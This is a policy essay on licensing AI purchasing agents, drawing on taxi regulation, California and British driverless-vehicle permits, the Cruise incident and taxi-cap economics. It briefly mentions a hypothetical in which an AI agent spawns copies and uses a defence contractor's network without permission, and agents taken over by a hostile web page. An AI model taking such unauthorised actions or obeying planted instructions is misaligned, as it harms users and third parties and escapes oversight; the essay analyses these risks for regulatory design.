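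No agent on OpenRouter's list could pass at that level on the airline tasks. A more realistic exam would set stricter pass marks for more serious mistakes. An agent might still deserve a licence if it picks a slightly worse flight one time in fifty, but not if it pays the wrong person that often.

The exam would also have to test the version that users get. Many models can spend more or less computation on a question before answering, and providers save money by choosing less. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered all 16 questions in a family correctly 80.5% of the time at a high setting and 63.1% at a low one. A provider could pass the exam at the high setting and then serve customers a less reliable agent at the low one.

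The test bookings that can expose hidden commissions could also catch this, along with faults that appear only after an update. The examiner does not always need to know the right answer. The regulator could send the same hotel request from twenty accounts within a few minutes, for a date with plenty of free rooms. If the agent booked the same room at €150 for some accounts and €190 for others, it would have treated some of them badly, and the regulator could ask the provider why.

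## Who should hold the licence when software does the work?

A taxi driver who passes the Knowledge gets a licence in his own name, and the examiners know that the man they tested is the one who will drive the cab. It is much harder to say what an AI agent's licence would cover. The agent that booked the Lisbon hotel may have run as ten thousand copies that evening, each serving a different user. Its provider may have switched to a new model overnight. The model may have come from one company and the payment tool from another, and the agent may have passed part of the job to a second agent that existed for forty seconds.

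### Counting agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) try to work out what counts as one agent. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets Anthropic's Claude speed up her home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from OpenAI and sends a group of small open models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent that called itself a version of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the small models no longer exist.

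A regulator could license the model, but one model may power a shopping agent, a coding tool and many other products, each with its own system prompt. It could license each running copy, but would then have to issue millions of licences, mostly to copies that stop running within minutes. It could also license the whole product, including its model, prompt and tools, which is closer to what users think they are hiring. But providers keep replacing those parts, so the product eventually differs from the one that passed the licensing exam.

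Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity links each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AI systems into groups that share the same goals, so that the law can penalise the group that did the harm. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. Punishing Anna will not deter Betty if Betty does not care about her. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to treat them as one and punish both.

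A licence for a purchasing agent clearly needs thin identity, because the regulator has to know whom to suspend. The case for thick identity is that nobody can supervise everything an agent does. The law punishes a shop worker who commits a crime as well as, or instead of, his employer, and Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish AI in the same way.

Arbel and colleagues argue that software does not have to fear penalties to be deterred by them. An agent that loses money or computing power can do less towards its goal, so a capable agent will try to avoid the loss. That is plausible for an agent that runs a warehouse for years on its own budget, but much less plausible for one that books a single hotel and stops, since it will have nothing left to lose by the time anyone finds the problem.

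### A company run by software

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and a public register would name its owners. The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that works as a signature. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to view network settings or spend up to $100.

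A shop would check the signature against the register before accepting an order. If the agent tried to spend more than the register allowed, the check would fail, just as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. The law would treat anything signed with the key as the A-corp's act, so a court would not need to know how many copies had taken part.

Arbel and colleagues expect self-interest to produce thick identity. A manager that shares its key with an AI system pursuing other goals will soon lose the A-corp's money, so the A-corps that survive should be those whose managers have the same goals.

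One proposal would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that agents are registered. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

The A-corp avoids the counting problem, but it would do little for the user in Lisbon. Users would often own their A-corps themselves, because one purpose of an A-corp is to separate the money an agent can spend from the rest of the user's savings. If the provider's system prompt had steered the Lisbon user's booking towards a hotel that paid commission, the register would lead an investigator to her, the victim, so it would have to name the provider as well.

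Limited liability is another weakness. An A-corp with €600 could pay for the room, but not for the €20,000 a hotel might lose if the agent made a large number of false bookings. Courts can make the owners of an underfunded company pay, but someone has to sue first. The scheme is also only registration in Friedman's sense, because no one tests the agent before it joins the register. It would need an exam or some other check to become a licence.

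### Permits for driverless taxis

Software already drives passengers for hire in California. The state handles the counting problem by issuing permits to companies and limiting each permit to the vehicles and conditions the company has described. A driverless taxi service needs two permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission, which also issues permits to ride-hailing companies, decides whether the company may charge passengers.

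The DMV issues its permit to the "manufacturer", a term state law applies to the company that installs the self-driving technology, even if another company built the car. Waymo is therefore responsible for the Jaguars it has converted, including parts bought from suppliers. The same rule would work for an agent that combines one company's model with another's payment tool. The provider that offered the combination to the public would hold the licence, and could use its contracts to recover money from a supplier whose part failed.

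California rewrote its safety rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to carry the public. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV reviews this evidence, sometimes with outside experts, but does not set its own driving test.

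California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to state the roads, weather and hours in which its cars can operate, and to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved area. The permit has no expiry date.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly regulates vehicle safety separately from passenger services. The government authorises vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and a company can apply for a separate permit to carry passengers. The permit exempts the service from ordinary taxi, private hire and bus law. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire car, the local licensing authority must consent, so Transport for London has a veto in London.

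| | California DMV permit | California utilities commission permit | British passenger permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The company that installs the self-driving technology | The company that carries the passengers | The company that runs the service |
| What it has to show | Test miles, a safety case and insurance or other financial cover | A DMV permit and a plan to keep passengers safe | That it can meet the permit's conditions, with local consent for taxi-like services |
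| What it reports | Crashes, plus quarterly figures on miles driven and immobilised cars | Quarterly trip data | How it protects passengers and serves older and disabled people |
| What can stop the service | An imminent hazard or misrepresented safety information, at once; other breaches usually after 30 days' notice | Breach of the commission's rules or loss of the DMV permit | Breach of the permit's conditions |

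In June 2025 the British government brought forward pilot passenger services to spring 2026 and planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full system for authorising vehicles would not yet be in place in late 2026. California has much more experience, including one serious failure.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

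The next morning Cruise employees held a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They described the crash without mentioning the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but that part did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left it out. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, and it left out the dragging again in a second report ten days after the crash.

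The utilities commission learned even less. A staff member stated in a declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) that a Cruise representative had phoned him on 3 October and said the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The caller did not mention that the car had then driven another 20 feet at seven miles an hour with the woman beneath it. The commission's analyst Dilgassa (2023) reported that it received the video on 19 October, and only in reply to a formal request for data.

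On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) gives four legal grounds, including unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and had then asked Cruise for the full footage. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it soon halted driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, *NHTSA*, 2024).

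Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm concluded that poor internet connections had kept regulators from seeing the video properly and that employees had stayed silent about what it showed, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who briefed regulators. In notes on the firm's report, Luu adds that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision.

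The law firm stopped short of finding that Cruise had concealed the truth. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million. The utilities commission collected $112,500, the most it could impose according to Claims Journal (2024), at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The suspension threatened Cruise far more than the fines did, because without permits it could not earn anything from driverless rides in its home city.

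A daily fine of $7,500 would be even weaker against a provider of AI agents. If the provider in the coffee machine example had earned its $5.6 million in commission over a year, it would have made about $15,000 a day, twice the fine.

The regulators did find out about the dragging, because a crash on a city street involves a victim, emergency crews and several agencies that talk to one another. When a purchasing agent overcharges its users, there is no similar outside evidence, and its provider may hold the only complete record. The employees who write to the regulator may not know what that record contains, as happened at Cruise.

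California's new rules rely less on the company's own account. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent, and an officer who has not stopped the car sends the DMV a copy directly. Cars must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. Britain's Act makes it a crime for the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold certain safety information, and their managers can also be guilty.

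### Suspending a purchasing agent

A city that suspends a dangerous taxi driver takes one driver off the road. All 950 of Cruise's cars needed the same software fix, so suspending only the car that dragged a woman would have achieved little. Copies of an AI purchasing agent also share their faults, so the regulator would need the power to suspend all of them at once.

A full suspension could strand users halfway through a trip with an unpaid hotel bill. California's DMV can now impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person in the car. A regulator of agents could similarly lower the spending limit or require a human to approve each payment. A fully suspended agent should still be able to cancel bookings and show users their records.

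Another of California's new rules would suit agents particularly well. Emergency officials can close an area, and within two minutes of receiving the message, a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it. If a hostile web page were taking control of agents, a regulator could stop the damage without suspending anyone by telling every provider to keep its agents away from that page.

### Reports and updates

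Incident reporting is harder to apply to agents that make purchases, because a bad purchase is harder to recognise than a crash. The regulator would have to list which events count as incidents, such as a payment above the user's limit, money sent to the wrong person, or an order that followed instructions planted by an outsider. It would also need the total number of purchases to calculate an incident rate, as the DMV does with miles driven.

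California requires a company to file a report even when it has had no crashes. The rule is worth copying because a provider that hid an incident would have to make a false statement instead of keeping quiet. The reports would still miss hidden commissions, because the provider would not regard them as incidents, so the regulator would have to find those with its own test bookings.

A regulator of agents should depart most from California's approach in its treatment of software updates. The DMV requires a new application, normally with 25,000 more test miles, when a company wants to use a new area or type of road, add a vehicle model, change its hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Removing a weather restriction or changing the level of automation also requires one. A software update alone is not on the list, and companies must promise to provide updates at least once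 a year, or as often as safety requires. Leaving updates off the list makes sense because Cruise's remedy was itself an update, and a slow approval process would have kept the faulty software in use for longer.

A similar list for agents might include raising the spending limit, adding a new kind of purchase, or removing a step where the user gives approval. But a provider could make none of these changes and still rewrite its system prompt to favour hotels that pay commission. It should therefore have to notify the regulator when it changes the model, the system prompt or its commission deals. A provider that rents its model from another company would need a contract guaranteeing advance notice of changes to the model.

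Retesting is also far cheaper for agents than for cars. At the prices in the previous section, 1,750 test purchases would cost about $1,600. A provider that updated its agent every week would spend roughly $83,000 a year on full retests, a heavy burden for a start-up. The regulator could instead run a small sample of test purchases after each change and repeat the full exam only if the results got worse. Urgent security fixes should go live at once and be tested afterwards.

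### Finding an agent

Suspending a taxi fleet is easy to enforce. The cars have number plates and drive on public streets, so people would notice within hours if a suspended company kept operating. A suspended AI agent could keep running from a server abroad, or return the next day under another name, and its visits to a booking site might look like those of an ordinary browser.

The register that Arbel and colleagues propose would identify agents much as number plates identify cars, but it would work only if businesses checked it. They concede that some businesses would prefer not to. A hotel that pays an agent's provider for bookings, for example, has a strong incentive to keep accepting them after a suspension. One remedy they propose is to make businesses that fail to check the register jointly liable for the harm.

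Payment companies may be better placed than hotels to check agents, because there are far fewer card networks and banks than hotels. A regulator could require them to refuse payments from suspended agents. This would work when an agent has its own payment credentials, as Visa's scheme for approved agents encourages, but not when it types in the user's card number. It also would not reach agents that negotiate or fill in forms without paying for anything.

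### Levels of autonomy

The person who uses an agent may also deserve some responsibility, depending on how much control she has. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a proposal from the Berlin think tank Interface, uses British law on self-driving cars as its model. Under the 2024 Act, a person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology.

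Interface sorts AI agents into five levels. At the lowest, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely responsible for what it does. At the highest, it decides when and how to act with very little human involvement, and the developer bears most of the responsibility. Responsibility begins to shift from the user to the developer at level 3 in the proposal's summary, but at level 4 in its main text. This inconsistency matters because many shopping agents could fall in this middle range.

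Interface hopes that the levels would encourage developers to build in more points of control, such as user approval for payments. But a provider could add an "approve" button mainly to shift the blame to the user. Unlike a driver, who can see the lorry ahead, the user who approves the Lisbon hotel cannot see what the agent left out. Her approval might reasonably make her responsible for the wrong dates, which she could have noticed, but not for a hidden commission.

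The level can also change within a single trip if the agent asks for approval only before spending more than €200. A licence could specify the level for each kind of task, as California's permits do for each company's cars, and require the provider to reapply before removing an approval step.

Interface argues that users should keep some responsibility, because otherwise they might use highly autonomous agents carelessly. It notes that the British government has to authorise a self-driving car before anyone can use it, whereas nobody authorises AI agents. Users therefore have to take more care in choosing an agent, although they are poorly placed to judge. If a regulator tested agents first, a user could reasonably meet that duty by checking that her agent had a current licence for the job.

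## Do limits on numbers serve the public?

A cap on the number of licenses keeps out people who meet the standard, as well as those who would fail an exam, so it needs a justification of its own.

The usual argument for limiting the number of cabs is that they add to congestion. *An Economic Analysis of Taxicab Regulation*, a 1984 FTC staff report by Frankena and Pautler, cites estimates for rush-hour roads in the Toronto area. Each extra mile driven towards the centre cost other road users about 38 cents, so a three-mile trip into town cost them more than a dollar. A mile in the opposite direction cost them only 4 cents.

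In the 1970s the economist Chanoch Shreiber added two more arguments, which the Institute of Transport Economics' *Impact of taxi market regulation* (2003) summarises. The first is that cheap cabs draw passengers away from buses and trains. The second is that people who lose their jobs in a recession crowd into cab driving because it is so easy to take up, and this hurts those who drive for a living. Another economist, Richard Coffman, replied that cities had better tools against congestion, and that governments had done badly at stabilising incomes in other markets, for example with farm price supports.

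A cap might also help a city enforce its other rules, because a driver who could lose a valuable licence has more reason to obey them. Frankena and Pautler reject this argument because cities did not seem to use suspensions to enforce those rules, and could demand a bond instead. Werbach proposes a bond for providers of AI agents.

### Why a city needs empty cabs

The case against a cap starts from the fact that empty cabs are useful. A passenger can hail only a cab with nobody in it, so her wait depends on how many cabs are vacant. The economist George Douglas published an early version of what became the standard model in 1972. If a city has *N* cabs on the road, and passengers take *Q* trips an hour that last *t* hours each, the number of vacant cabs is

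V = N − Qt

Suppose a city caps its cabs at 1,000, and passengers take 2,000 trips an hour, each lasting 18 minutes. Then 600 cabs are busy and 400 are vacant. If demand rises by half, to 3,000 trips an hour, 900 cabs are busy and only 100 are vacant. If the wait is inversely proportional to the number of vacant cabs, it quadruples, for example from three minutes to twelve. Another 300 cabs would have kept the wait at three minutes, but the cap prevents the city from adding them.

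In practice, a twelve-minute wait would put many people off, so the city would probably never record 3,000 trips. A regulator who counts only completed trips will therefore underestimate the shortage.

Free entry does not guarantee the right number of cabs either. Suppose a cab costs $30 an hour to run, including the driver's pay. With 2,000 trips an hour, 1,000 cabs break even at a fare of $15. With 3,000 trips, they break even at $10. Some passengers would rather pay $15 and wait three minutes, and others would rather pay $10 and wait twelve. But people hailing cabs in the street cannot choose between these, because a driver who cuts his fare cannot tell passengers further up the road. Douglas therefore expected fares to drift upwards. That is a reason to regulate fares, but not to limit the number of cabs.

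Even without a cap, there may be too few cabs. An extra vacant cab shortens the wait for everyone, but its driver earns only from his own passengers. Arnott and Anas (1993) conclude in *Two Notes* that governments should subsidise taxi travel, at least where prices already reflect other costs such as congestion. In the example, doubling both cabs and trips would leave 800 cabs vacant and halve the wait. The subsidy would cover the cost of the cabs' idle time. If 400 vacant cabs were ideal, the subsidy would be $12,000 an hour, or $6 a trip, and passengers would pay the other $9.

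Congestion is an argument for limiting the number of cabs, but Frankena and Pautler thought it too weak to justify a limit, partly because private cars cause congestion too. Passengers who cannot find a cab may also drive instead.

### Yellow cabs outside Manhattan

New York had 11,787 taxi medallions for roughly half a century until 1996, and only about 13,200 by 2011. CityLab (2011) reports that a survey one Tuesday evening that summer found 92% of yellow cabs in Manhattan below 110th Street and another 4% at the two main airports. The remaining 4% served everywhere else, including Harlem and nearly all of the four outer boroughs, where about four in five New Yorkers live. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Case Study New York City Taxis*, people in the outer boroughs had to book a car in advance or hail one that could not legally stop for them.

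The cap was one cause, and fares were another. Meter rates were the same in Manhattan and the outer boroughs, so drivers went where they would find the next passenger soonest. In The New York Sun's *An Ocean in the Boroughs*, Matthew Daus, who chaired the city's taxi commission, compared Manhattan to an ocean and the outer boroughs to a puddle. With enough extra cabs, drivers in Manhattan would have waited longer between passengers, and some would have tried Brooklyn or the Bronx, but the cap prevented this. Buchholz (2016), who modelled the movements of yellow cabs, blames both the cap and fixed fares for leaving empty cabs in some areas and unmet demand in others.

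New York State created a second kind of taxi, painted green, which could pick up passengers in the street only outside central Manhattan and the airports. Yellow cab interests challenged the law, but the state's highest court upheld it in 2013. The city's taxi commission, the TLC, reported that drivers had bought all 6,000 permits on offer in the first year, which suggests that the shortage was real. Ride-hailing then arrived and served the same neighbourhoods without a medallion. Almost all the green cabs are now gone, according to The Autopian's *How New York Got Green Cabs And Why They're Almost All Gone*.

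### When American cities lifted their caps

Around 1980 several American cities stopped limiting the number of taxis. Many also stopped setting fares, which makes it harder to tell what caused the changes that followed. The table uses figures from the best-known comparison, by Teal and Berglund (1987), as reproduced by the Institute of Transport Economics. The last column combines the fare increases before and after deregulation.

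| City and year of deregulation | Number of cabs | Daily trips per cab | Fares from deregulation to 1984 | Consumer prices from deregulation to 1984 | Fares from 1971 to 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 1979 | +33% | −48% | +52% | +46% | +110% |
| San Diego, 1979 | +127% | −37% | +72% | +46% | +172% |
| Phoenix, 1982 | +83% | −34% | +36% | +9% | +126% |
| Tucson, 1982 | +33% | −38% | +28% | +9% | +186% |

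After deregulation, taxi prices rose faster than other prices in all four cities, which disappointed people who had expected competition to lower fares. But regulators had mostly let fares fall behind inflation during the 1970s. Even after these increases, fares in Seattle and Phoenix rose less between 1971 and 1984 than consumer prices, which rose by about 160%.

A comparison with cities that kept their rules is more informative. *Effekter av taxinäringens avreglering* (Fölster, 1993), a study of Swedish taxi deregulation, cites Teal and Berglund's averages for 1971 to 1984. Fares rose by 143% in 14 deregulated cities and by 133% in seven regulated ones, while the number of cabs rose by 55% in the deregulated cities and 10% in the regulated ones. Relative to their starting levels, fares in the deregulated cities therefore ended only about 4% higher than in the regulated ones.

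Passengers probably waited less, though few cities measured waiting times. In San Diego the average wait for a cab ordered by phone was 10 minutes in 1978. It rose to 13 minutes in late 1979, then fell to 8 a year later, when the city had about 50% more cabs than before. The simple model would predict a bigger drop, but many of the new cabs went to taxi ranks, and waits at the busiest ranks fell to seconds.

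Teal and Berglund also report that the share of San Diego phone orders that cab companies refused or failed to meet rose from 5% to 18%. Frankena and Pautler doubt the comparison because the companies knew about the first survey while it was under way but not about the second, which also included an unusual number of short trips.

Drivers were worse off. Trips per cab fell by a third or more in all four cities, though the Seattle figure may be based on incomplete records. Teal and Berglund estimate that drivers' real earnings in San Diego fell by 30%.

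Fölster tried to weigh such gains and losses for Stockholm after Sweden lifted its limits on cab numbers and fares in July 1990. He found that waits fell by an average of seven minutes a trip and that passengers valued each hour of waiting saved at about 480 kronor. Stockholm had too few cabs before deregulation, when adding enough to save an hour of waiting would have cost 350 kronor, and too many by mid-1991, when it cost nearly 3,000. Even so, he estimated that the shorter waits and extra trips were worth 295 million kronor more than the additional cabs cost. He blamed the excess on high fares, which persisted because customers found it hard to compare prices.

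### Airport queues and the return of limits

Most of the trouble in American cities came from airports. The number of cabs licensed to serve Seattle's airport rose from about 35 to 208. Passengers there normally take the first cab in the queue, so a driver gains nothing by charging less than the driver behind him. High fares attracted more cabs, which then waited longer for each passenger. In Phoenix the wait reached two to three hours. After waiting that long, drivers did not want a passenger going two miles, and drivers at some airports refused short trips.

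The economist Richard Zerbe estimated that by early 1984 Seattle fares for cabs ordered by phone were 14% lower than they would have been under regulation, while other fares were 8% higher. In *Seattle Taxis*, he warns that a city has several taxi markets and that a policy may work in one and fail in another. Results were less encouraging in Phoenix, where Teal, in *Impacts of Comprehensive Urban Transportation Deregulation in Arizona*, found that the largest company raised its price from 85 cents to $1.20 a mile and that no new competitor undercut it.

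Phoenix's airport had price competition for about six months. Drivers of taxis and shared vans could advertise their prices inside the terminal, and many bargained with passengers. The airport banned the practice after tourism and convention interests complained that it looked like a bazaar.

Many cities eventually restored their limits. A 1993 Price Waterhouse study, commissioned by a taxi industry foundation, found that nine of the 13 cities that had fully opened entry had gone back to regulation. Frankena and Pautler, who support open entry, found that pressure to restore limits came mainly from taxi companies and from businesses worried about their city's image. In Atlanta they found no evidence that local residents had complained. Indianapolis and Fresno did receive more complaints, but neither city had gained cabs, so extra cabs cannot have been the reason.

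Caps still have some independent support. Schaller Consulting's *Entry Controls in Taxi Regulation* (2007) compares 43 American and Canadian communities and concludes that limits are essential where passengers mostly hail cabs in the street or use ranks. Without limits, too many cabs compete for the same passengers, and the quality of vehicles and drivers declines. Where most people order by phone, limits often lead to shortages.

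Frankena and Pautler would shorten the queues by lowering the maximum fare until fewer drivers found it worthwhile to wait. That targets the cause more directly than a cap on the number of cabs, and it saves passengers money. A lower fare will not make drivers maintain their cars, but inspections can.

A user can compare AI agent providers before she needs one, as she can when ordering a cab by phone but not when joining an airport queue. That weakens the case for a cap on providers. However, the agent she chooses may not compare sellers for her. In Microsoft's artificial market, agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, and adding more sellers would not lower prices for a buyer who does that.

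### New York's pause on ride-hailing licences

In August 2018 New York's city council imposed a one-year pause on licensing most new for-hire vehicles, including cars working for Uber and Lyft. It exempted wheelchair-accessible cars, and the taxi commission kept restrictions in place after the year ended. The number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and the council wanted time to study congestion. It also wanted to protect drivers' earnings, after several drivers had killed themselves that year.

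Mayor Bill de Blasio had proposed a similar cap in 2015 but withdrew it after Uber campaigned fiercely against it. Streetsblog NYC questioned his motives because the yellow cab industry had donated heavily to his campaign. But the crowding was real, and Streetsblog NYC reported that the fastest-growing app-based companies did 72% of their business in Manhattan south of 60th Street, where most passengers had decent public transport.

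Studies of other cities differ on how much ride-hailing slows traffic. Erhardt and colleagues (2019) estimated that traffic delays in San Francisco grew by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have grown by only 22% without ride-hailing. Tarduno (2021) studied Austin, which Uber and Lyft left in 2016 for a year, and found that the two companies reduced daytime speeds by about 2%.

The effect of New York's pause is hard to isolate. In February 2019 the state added a $2.75 surcharge to most ride-hailing trips in Manhattan below 96th Street, and the city introduced minimum pay for drivers at about the same time. A year later, the pandemic sharply reduced traffic.

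The pause was also a blunt way to reduce traffic, because it left more than 100,000 cars on the road, and any of them could spend more hours in Manhattan. In 2019 the city tried to cut the share of time that ride-hailing cars spent driving empty in the busiest part of Manhattan from 41% to 31%, but a court struck the rule down.

Since January 2025, drivers have had to pay to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, normally $9 a day for a car at busy times. Ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50 a trip instead, and taxi passengers pay 75 cents. State officials reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the area in the first year. Unlike a cap on taxis, such a charge also covers private cars. But it requires political will, and New York City's *Taxi Strategic Plan 2022* (2022) promised to lobby for taxis to be exempt from any additional fees.

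### What AI agents could crowd

Websites can relieve congestion by adding servers, whereas cities can hardly widen their streets, so congestion online is mostly a matter of who pays for the extra capacity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, reported that page visits by AI bots responding to a user's request grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. AI bots of all kinds, excluding Google's main crawler, still made only about 4% of requests for web pages.

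A bot's visit to a website can cost the site more than a person's. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to them, while bots also fetch obscure pages from its central servers. Most of those bots were collecting material in bulk, not running errands for users.

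Agents that run errands also tend to look at more pages than people do. Suppose a person views 20 pages before booking a hotel and an agent views 400, each costing the booking site a hundredth of a cent. The agent's search costs the site 4 cents, which hardly matters if it leads to a booking. But if only one such search in a hundred does, each booking costs the site $4. Airlines already track the number of searches per booking, and some charge travel agencies that search too much.

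Adding servers does not help when the goods are scarce. Suppose 10,000 people want 1,000 concert tickets. If only one person's agent tries every second, that person will probably get a ticket. If everyone's agent does, each person is back to a 10% chance, and the site has to handle 36 million requests an hour.

Ticket resellers have done this for years with simpler software. In August 2025 the FTC sued a Maryland company that had allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for a single Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per customer. India's railways reported in 2025 that bots accounted for up to half of login attempts in the first five minutes after last-minute tickets went on sale. Passengers now have to verify their identity to buy these tickets online, and authorised ticket agents may not book them in the first half hour of sales.

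Agents can also take up people's time. An agent that negotiates by email with 50 hotels for one stay may get the user a better price, but 49 hotels will have answered for nothing. At five minutes a reply, they lose about four hours of staff time. The same thing is happening in recruitment. By mid-2025 LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier, as applicants began using AI to write and submit them.

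### Charges, rate limits and ballots

A cap on the number of agents would do little about these problems, because one agent can send ten requests or ten million. Agents are also hard to count, as Arbel and colleagues describe. If the law counted running copies, a provider could give each copy more work. If it counted products, a single licensed product could serve the whole country.

A cap would also create a shortage of agents. A cab has to be on the road before a passenger needs it, but a provider can usually start another copy of an agent on demand. Suppose the law allowed a provider 1,000 copies and each task took three minutes. The provider could complete at most 20,000 tasks an hour, and any further users would have to wait, even though another copy might cost only a few cents to run. A cap would only make competition for concert tickets less fair, because people whose agents had licences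 would have a better chance than everyone else.

Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a visitor can send in a given time, are more useful. Many websites already have them. They would quickly stop a faulty grocery agent from flooding a shop with requests. A sensible limit would apply to each user, because a provider with ten million users needs far more requests than a hobbyist, but the website would need to know which user an agent represents. A fixed limit also blocks harmless requests at night, when the servers are quiet.

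Charging for each request avoids that waste if the price falls when demand is low. At a hundredth of a cent per page, an agent that checked a hotel's price every minute for 30 days would make 43,200 requests and cost its provider $4.32. Checking once an hour would cost about 7 cents, and the provider could decide whether that was often enough. The main danger is that a platform with its own agent could overcharge competitors, which is why Warner's draft bill ties such fees to the cost of access.

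Charging for requests is a poor way to allocate driving tests or medical appointments, because wealthier people could afford to send more of them. A ballot is fairer. Each person enters once, with proof of identity, and the authority draws the winners at random. Applying faster or more often doesn't improve anyone's chances, so nobody has a reason to run an agent to do it. The drawback is that people with urgent needs have the same chance as everyone else unless the authority sets places aside for them.

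To protect their attention, recipients could require a small deposit with each message and return it if the message was serious. At 10 cents a message, a job seeker who sent 30 applications would risk $3, while someone who sent 100,000 would risk $10,000. An employer could abuse this by keeping every deposit, so an independent service might have to hold the money.

Limits on volume can also make sense while an agent is on trial. A regulator could cap a new travel agent at 1,000 bookings a month until its error rate was known, much as Utah required closer review of Doctronic's first patients. Such a cap limits the damage a bad agent can do without protecting its competitors, as long as every new agent can get the cap raised by meeting the same published standard.

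## Should the agent's charges and commissions be regulated?

The 1662 Act of Parliament that limited London to 400 hackney coaches also capped their fares. Most cities that license taxis have since regulated fares in some way, mainly to protect passengers who cannot compare prices at the kerb.

The taximeter, which reached London and New York cabs in the 1900s, made fare rules easier to enforce. It applies official rates to the distance and time, so the driver cannot make up a fare at the end of the ride. In Nevada, for example, *NRS 706.8849* prohibits drivers from charging more than the meter shows. But the metered fare is based on the route the driver took, even if it was the wrong one, so he can still earn more by taking a longer route.

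A taxi ride through an unfamiliar city is a credence good, like the Lisbon booking. Economists distinguish three ways to cheat the buyer. Overtreatment means supplying more than she needs, such as a detour. Overcharging means billing her for more than she received, such as by tampering with the meter. Undertreatment means doing too little. It is rare in taxis because the passenger can usually tell whether she has reached her hotel, but an AI agent could easily check three booking sites when it should have checked thirty.

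### Undercover passengers in Athens

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) measured this kind of cheating in Athens. Undercover passengers with hidden GPS devices took 348 rides on 16 routes (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). They worked in groups of three, taking separate taxis from the same rank to the same destination a minute or two apart. One gave only the address, in Greek. Another added, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the Greek fare system either.

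Drivers' detours were about twice as long, on average, for the two passengers who admitted not knowing the city as for the local. About one in five of the English speakers paid more than the official fare for the distance driven, compared with about one in twenty of the Greek speakers. Passengers' apparent wealth seemed to make no difference, and most drivers were honest.

The dishonest drivers tended to cheat where the passenger could not check. They took Greeks from other cities on detours but usually billed them correctly, because the same fare rules apply throughout Greece. The official fare therefore protected foreigners least, although they needed it most. If providers of AI agents behave similarly, a user is more likely to pay too much for a room than to pay for one she never had, which she would notice.

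The fare structure also rewarded detours. In a 2011 version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas and colleagues estimated that a driver earned 37 cents a minute after fuel costs on a detour and 16 cents in a traffic jam.

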